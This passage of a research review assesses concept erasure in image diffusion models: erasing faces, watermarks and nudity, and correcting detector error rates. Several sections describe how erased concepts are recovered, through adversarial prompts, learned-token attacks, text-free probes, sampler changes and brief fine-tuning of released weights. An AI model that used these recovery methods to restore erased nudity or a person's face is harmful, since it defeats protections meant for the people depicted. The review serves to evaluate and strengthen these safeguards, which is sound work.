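An anchor who looks too much like the person gives the model little to change. If the two are too different, the model may have to pass through parts of the identity space where it can't draw realistic faces. PIU measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and picks an anchor at random from people whose similarity is within 0.01 of a chosen value. In a trial with 20 people, the results were:

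| Similarity of anchor | Similarity to the erased person afterwards | Similarity of other people to themselves | Change in other people's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.712 | 0.468 |
| 0.2 | 0.392 | 0.713 | 0.269 |
| 0.3 | 0.463 | 0.716 | 0.464 |

The last column is a distance between sets of pictures, and lower is better. Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose 0.2 as the best compromise, but the evidence for it is weak, since 0.1 erased more and preserved other people's identities equally well. 0.2 does better only in the last column, where 0.1 and 0.3 do about equally badly, which looks more like chance than a trend. They also write that more distant anchors lower the combined score for forgetting and preservation, but in their table that score is highest at 0.1. The better setting for someone who wants their face erased is probably 0.1.

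The main experiment erased 50 celebrities, one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model:

| Method | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity of other people to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE, a text-based eraser | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID, an earlier identity eraser | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Only PIU does well in both columns. It changed just 4.3% of the weights, all in cross-attention layers that respond strongly to identity. A second face-recognition network, which was not used in the training or the generator, gave nearly the same results.

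When Cancino Estrada and colleagues grouped the dataset's photos by person, a photo's closest match usually had a similarity of around 0.8 if it showed the same person and around 0.25 if it showed someone else, with a natural dividing line near 0.4. By that standard, at 0.31, the new faces look like different people who somewhat resemble the original. PIU's average combined score of 89 supports this. The score can reach about 100 if the recognition network never matches a new picture to the erased person, and a single match in 25 pictures would reduce it to 20.

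The anchors are real people too, so after the erasure, a request for one celebrity's face produces pictures that resemble another celebrity, who has not agreed to it. An invented face, as in SUGAR, would avoid this. PIU also hasn't been tested on many erasures from the same model. Kim and colleagues found that, for individual portraits, earlier targets can return in that situation.

### Changing the image encoder

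*IREU* works on generators that combine a photo of a person with a text prompt, for example to show them in a different setting. It changes only the CLIP image encoder that processes the photo, not the denoising network.

To find which of the encoder's output numbers represent identity, the method swaps another face into the photo and compares the two embeddings. It selects the 40% of numbers that change most. The choice of face matters little, since the selections for ten different faces overlapped by 70% on average, compared with 40% by chance. If $z$ is the original embedding, $z_s$ the embedding after the swap, and $M$ a mask that keeps the selected numbers, the encoder learns to produce:

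$$\tilde z = z + \alpha M \odot (z - z_s)$$

As printed, this moves the embedding away from the swapped face. If one number in the embedding is 1.0 for the original photo and 0.8 after the swap, the target is 21 when $\alpha$ is 100, the value used in the experiments. The encoder therefore learns to push the photo's embedding far outside the normal range instead of giving it the other person's identity. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 would make the target 0.8, the swapped value.

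The method still worked well. After training on one photo of a person, the generator produced faces with a similarity of 0.01 to that photo and 0.15 to other photos of the same person. The second number matters more, because users won't limit themselves to the training photo. *LEGATO* (2026), a later eraser for GANs, includes a similar test for the same reason. When *IREU* erased five people at once, 54 participants judged that 12.5% of the before-and-after pairs showed the same person, compared with 59% for an earlier method that changes the denoising network.

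The edited encoder also worked in a second generator, PhotoMaker, without further training. Pictures of erased people had a similarity of 0.14 to those made before the change, compared with 0.84 for pictures of other people. This is convenient for a company that runs several generators on its own servers. But if the weights are public, a user can easily swap the original encoder back in. PIU's changes are harder to undo because they are in the denoising network.

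## How can one tell that the concept is gone?

A claim that a concept is gone can mean that it appears less often in ordinary use, that it does not return even when someone tries to bring it back, or that the model has lost the ability to draw it. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. STEREO, an eraser that trains against adversarial prompts, kept Taylor Swift's face from returning under all six text-based attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried, but the face returned in 94% of cases under their text-free probe.

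Which claim matters depends on the concept. Hardly anyone will attack a model to get a watermark, so it is usually enough to measure how often watermarks appear in ordinary use. Some users will try to bring back nudity and private people's faces. Whether the model has lost the ability to produce the concept matters most to a developer who releases the weights, because users can then train the model further.

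### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Nearly every rate of appearance comes from a detector, and detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a share $b$ of pictures has the concept, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, it flags $rb + f(1-b)$ of all pictures. Solving for the true share gives:

$$b = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{r - f}$$

After Geom-Erasing, the detector still flagged 7.3% of pictures as watermarked. Suppose it catches 90% of watermarks and wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. The true share of watermarked pictures would then be $(0.073 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or about 2.7%. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 27 would have a watermark. The detector would flag about 24 of those and 49 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be clean.

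The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. This table applies the formula to the watermark rates before and after Geom-Erasing, keeping recall at 90%:

| Assumed false positive rate | True share before | True share after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 42% |
| 5% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 62% |
| 7% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 92% |

The uncorrected figures show a reduction of 34%. Liu and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for their detector, so the true effect could be anything from a modest improvement to near-complete removal.

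The detector's false positive rate is easy to measure. Someone could pick out 1,000 clean pictures by eye and run the detector on them. If it flagged 50, the false positive rate would probably be between 3.7% and 6.5%, and the true watermark rate after erasure would probably be between about 1% and 4%. The clean pictures should come from the edited model, because erasure can change the detector's errors. For example, VisualErase sometimes replaces nudity with a blur, and NudeNet often mistakes blurs for nudity.

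### How many pictures are enough?

A test that finds no examples of the concept only sets an upper limit on how often it appears. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no examples in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A clean result on 1,000 pictures therefore still allows a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that makes a million pictures a day could produce 3,000 with the concept. If the detector catches only 90% of pictures that contain the concept, the limit rises to 0.33%.

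Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, drew 1,500 pictures from each of a series of edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 models. Two of the erasers, UCE and RECE, calculate new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them. The table gives the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged:

| Method | Explicit prompts | I2P's sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5% | 14.1% |
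| UCE | 16.4% | at least 8.0% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Safe Latent Diffusion looks fairly effective on I2P and nearly useless on explicit prompts. How often a concept appears therefore depends on the test prompts as well as the model. The same must be true of watermarks, since prompts for "vector art" would produce them much more often than prompts about furniture.

Whether an erased concept reappears can also depend on the sampler. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested erased objects and styles with their usual sampler, which adds no new noise during generation, and the concepts hardly ever appeared. With a common sampler that adds noise at each step, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 13% of pictures from ESD-u, 17% from UCE and 20% from ESD-x. These figures may count only the best of several pictures,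 as another test in the paper does, in which case they overstate the effect. But users can change the sampler with one setting, so a test of ordinary use should include popular samplers.

When the concept is very rare, measuring its rate by sampling takes many pictures. Zhu proposes to estimate the rate from inside the model, by measuring how strongly one has to push its denoising process before the concept appears. In theory, the smallest sufficient push equals $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model draws the concept unaided. In practice, the estimates are only good for ranking erasers. For nudity, the estimate for RECE is 224.5, which would mean that the model practically never draws it, yet NudeNet flagged 1.4% of its pictures. But in all 18 comparisons between two erasers of the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the eraser that had the higher estimate.

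### When one detector both trains and scores

Moon and colleagues used the same classifier to pick the faces with a beard and to count the beards that remained. Liu and colleagues trained one QR code detector and used it both to label the training images and to score the results. They did the same with their text-recognition program.

Scoring an eraser with the classifier it learned from tends to make erasure look more complete than it is. Suppose 22% of generated faces have a full beard, which the classifier recognises, and another 5% have stubble, which it misses. The eraser may remove every full beard and leave the stubble. The measured rate then falls from 22% to zero, while the true rate falls from 27% to 5%. The correction formula doesn't help, because the classifier catches 81% of beards before the erasure and none afterwards. The eraser may also remove harmless things that the classifier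 mistakes for beards, such as shadows on the chin, and this improves its score.

In Geom-Erasing, the model can still learn to draw the kinds of QR codes that the detector misses, and the detector will probably miss them in the output too. This undercount is likely to be small for QR codes, which are large and easy to detect, and larger for faint watermarks if the same detector scored those.

A second detector reduces the problem if it makes different mistakes. For their attack test, Moon and colleagues trained another classifier, because an attack might fool the first one without producing a visible fringe. But the second classifier differed from the first only in its random seed, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. The 13 participants who counted glasses in the glasses experiment are a better check, and they also found a large drop.

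*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on erasing nudity more reliably across different starting noises, uses NudeNet to guide training and a separate detector, Open-NSFW2, to score the results. VisualErase is less consistent about using separate detectors for training and scoring. For Taylor Swift's face, it used the same celebrity detector to check the training pairs and to score the attacks.

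### A different judge, a different winner

An independent detector can still raise false alarms. NudeNet did so on VisualErase's pictures, which led Xiang and colleagues to build the replacement judge described earlier. This judge counts a picture only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. LlavaGuard, a model that assesses whether images are safe, must give positive answers to two questions. In addition, either LlavaGuard must be very confident about the anatomy or NudeNet must be at least 70% confident.

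The choice of judge changes which eraser looks best. This table gives the success rate of one strong prompt attack on nudity:

| Model | According to NudeNet | According to the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0% |

Three other erasers resist this attack better than VisualErase by NudeNet's count, but VisualErase ties for first place by the new judge's. Xiang and colleagues built the new judge, which is a reason for caution, though people labelled its 83 calibration pictures, and the judge scored them, without information about which model had made each one. The calibration set is also small. The judge raised no false alarms on the 64 harmless pictures, but its false positive rate could still be almost 5%. With only 19 explicit pictures, its true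 recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

In Zhu's experiments, by contrast, changing the detector did not change the ranking. A detector built on CLIP flagged between 29% and 99% of the pictures, far more than NudeNet did, but put the original model and the three weight-editing erasers in the same order. Those erasers' scores differed widely. When several erasers all score close to zero, as in the earlier comparison, the detector's mistakes can decide the order.

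### The worst prompts

An average can hide a few prompts that fail badly, so I2P has a second measure, the expected maximum. Write $s_i$ for the share of prompt $i$'s ten images that the classifiers flag. One draws 25 prompts at random, takes the highest share among them, repeats this many times and averages the results:

$$\text{expected maximum} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1, \dots, s_{25})\right]$$

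Geom-Erasing brought the overall rate of flagged images down to 9%, but the worst of 25 prompts still typically gave about 63% flagged images. On this worst-prompt measure, Liu and colleagues report 97% for the original model, 80% with a negative prompt and 72% with Safe Latent Diffusion.

Liu and colleagues describe the score as the chance that 25 prompts produce at least one unsafe image, but their numbers don't fit that description. At an overall rate of 9%, that chance would be $1 - 0.91^{25}$, or about 90%, with one image per prompt, and close to 100% with ten.

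If every prompt had the same 9% risk, the expected maximum would be about 0.30. The much higher score means the flagged images cluster on certain prompts, which a developer could examine. Some of the clusters may be false alarms, since a classifier that misclassifies one subject will probably flag most of the ten images that show it.

### Does the concept stay away under attack?

Besides VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues tested other erasers of Van Gogh's style with the same six text-based attacks and the text-free probe. The table gives the share of cases in which a classifier recognised the style:

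| Eraser | Prompts that ask for it | Most successful text-based attack | Text-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four erasers appear to work when tested only on ordinary prompts. AdvUnlearn also resists prompt attacks, which resemble its training. None succeeded in more than 2% of cases, but an attack that learns a new token succeeded in 44%. The percentages seem to come from 50 cases each, too few to distinguish AdvUnlearn from ESD on the text-free probe. Even VisualErase's result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

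For nudity, the probe succeeded in 42% of cases on the original model and in none after VisualErase. It succeeded in 39% to 48% of cases after the other eight erasers, so by this test those eight had removed nothing.

A successful probe isn't always evidence about the model. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the probe, reports that an unconstrained version could reconstruct a concept even when the network's weights were random. Such a network has learned nothing, so the picture must have come from the probe. The current version, which produced the figures above, rejects results that don't behave like normal denoising. But the same group designed both the probe and VisualErase, and VisualErase trains the unprompted prediction that the probe relies on. A test by another group, with other probes, would be more convincing.

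### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an eraser can work. In avoidance, the model still knows the concept, but its guidance now leads elsewhere. In removal, the concept itself has become unlikely, whatever the guidance. To tell them apart, they tested seven erasers on ten objects and three painting styles with several unrelated probes. In one of these, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model had to finish the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept for six of the erasers:

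| Eraser | Prompts that ask for it | Learned-token attack | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x seem to make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent seems to remove it. The last column shows that the erasers that resist the probes best also damage unrelated concepts most, so they may resist partly because the model draws everything worse.

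One probe isn't enough to show that a concept is gone. STEREO resisted the learned token about as well as Task Vector did, but it was more than three times as likely to complete a half-finished picture of the concept. In other cases, adding noise during sampling brought back a church after both attacks that optimise the input had failed.

Another probe, in which the edited models filled in a missing part of a picture of the concept, is harder to interpret. The classifier still recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. But it saw the whole picture, so it could have recognised a church, for example, from the half that had not been removed. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone are more informative, and they fell from 29.5 to between 22.7 and 26.9.

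A probe that uses no text is the natural test for implicit concepts, but no one seems to have published such a test on a model with watermarks, QR codes or stray text erased.

### Has the model lost the ability?

With enough example pictures, anyone can teach an image generator almost any concept. A claim that a model has lost a concept therefore needs evidence that bringing the concept back is about as hard as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

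Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how quickly further training restores what ESD and UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ten objects and five painting styles, and two kinds of training. One reverses ESD's own objective, and the other teaches the model from example pictures. For the objects, the average share that a classifier recognised was:

| Eraser | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed training | After training on examples |
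|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one object, each kind of training took less than seven minutes on a consumer graphics card. So if a developer releases the weights, a determined user can undo either eraser in minutes.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the concept was still in the model. The training on examples uses a method designed to teach models new subjects, so it might have worked nearly as well on a model that had never seen a parachute. Liu and Zhang have no such model for comparison. The notation in the formula suggests that the signal in the reversed training comes from the original model, although the text elsewhere attributes it to the erased one. If it came from the original, this training shows only that one can copy the concept back.

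The results for styles are less reliable. After the model is trained on examples, Caravaggio's style has a CLIP score of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the original model. A score of 0.97 is far above the usual range for a picture and a text, so it probably measures something else.

### An audit from inside the network

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) presents an audit that works without changing the model's weights or the prompts. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that express another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The audit identifies features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after erasure. It then strengthens about 30 of them while the edited model generates images, and checks whether the concept returns more often than when randomly chosen features are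 strengthened.

The study covers six erasers and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable pictures to test. The concept counted as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and also did so in a statistical test:

| Kind of concept | Recovered | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 | 28 |
| Painting styles | 5 | 19 |
| Characters and logos | 9 | 20 |

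The total of 40 is somewhat generous. Shi, Wei and colleagues ran the audit with two rules for choosing where to intervene, and counted a combination if either rule succeeded on the same test pictures. One rule alone recovered 22 combinations, and the other 37. In nine of the 40, the result also failed their check that the rest of the scene had survived, and some pictures had cat fur but no cat.

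For cats erased with UCE, the main experiment recovered the concept in 76% of pictures. In a fresh test with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 new pictures, compared with none of 48 for random features. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it falls short of the study's own 20-point threshold. In a separate sample, human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed a cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

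Shi, Wei and colleagues caution that recovering a concept doesn't prove the edited model still knew it. The strengthened features carry information from the original model, and they could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats, or only enough general drawing ability to follow detailed instructions for drawing one. A failed recovery doesn't prove removal either, because a simpler intervention brought back the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in cases where the chosen features failed.

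The ASICS logo is the closest thing to a watermark in the study. The audit recovered the logo after UCE but not after the four other erasers that could be tested. However, each eraser had targeted the logo by name, which isn't possible for a watermark.

### What can an oracle model settle?

An oracle model, which can draw everything except the concept, would supply the comparison that these audits lack. If a probe could get the concept from the oracle as easily as from the edited model, its success would not be evidence of leftover knowledge. If the probe worked only on the edited model, some knowledge of the concept must have remained there. A network with random weights, the control in *TINA+*, is a weaker substitute because it can't draw anything.

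An oracle also helps estimate the rate in ordinary use. Any picture the detector flags in a truly clean model's output is a false alarm, so the share it flags is its false positive rate. This works only if the oracle is clean, and the one in Liu and colleagues' watermark experiment may not have been, because it started from ordinary Stable Diffusion.

Moon and colleagues' oracle has a similar problem. The main text says that they trained it from scratch without images of the feature, but the appendix says that they started from the already trained model. If the appendix is right, the oracle was produced by an eraser (further training on clean images) and may still be able to draw a fringe. If an erased model matched the oracle's rate, that would then be evidence of good suppression but not of lost ability.

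Even a perfect oracle has limits as a reference. Leaving out every photo with a fringe removes 30,709 of CelebA's 202,599 pictures, along with everything else they show, so the oracle differs from the original model in more than the fringe. It might also draw a fringe by combining other things it has learned. And two models can draw a concept equally rarely without being equally easy to retrain, so comparing rates alone reveals little about what the models can do.

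Oracles are rare mainly because training them takes so much compute. Moon and colleagues report that training an oracle for one of their face generators took about three days on eight graphics cards, while the erasure took about ten minutes on four. A clean training run for Stable Diffusion would take vastly more compute. Training a small diffusion model from scratch twice, once with watermarked photos and once without, would be feasible and could at least show which probes can distinguish the two versions.

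### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

Most of this evidence comes from versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. This includes the main results for Geom-Erasing, DUO and VisualErase, as well as Zhu's measurements and the reversibility study. Zhu chose version 1.4 because all four audited methods were publicly available for it.

Some recent work covers newer models. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an eraser on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and Flux 1.0, which is newer and has a different design. They report that it cut the success rate of attacks almost fivefold compared with the strongest rival. They also found that concepts erased by earlier methods could still be recovered from inside the network. *TINA+* reports that its probe works on more than one architecture.

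The evidence on Flux is still thin. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, the original FLUX.1 [dev] failed the nudity test in 1,554 of 4,000 pictures, and some failures remained after erasure. Shi, Wei and colleagues tried their audit on a faster version, FLUX.1-schnell, with one eraser and one dog breed. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. These experiments cover objects, styles and nudity, but not watermarks, QR codes or stray text.
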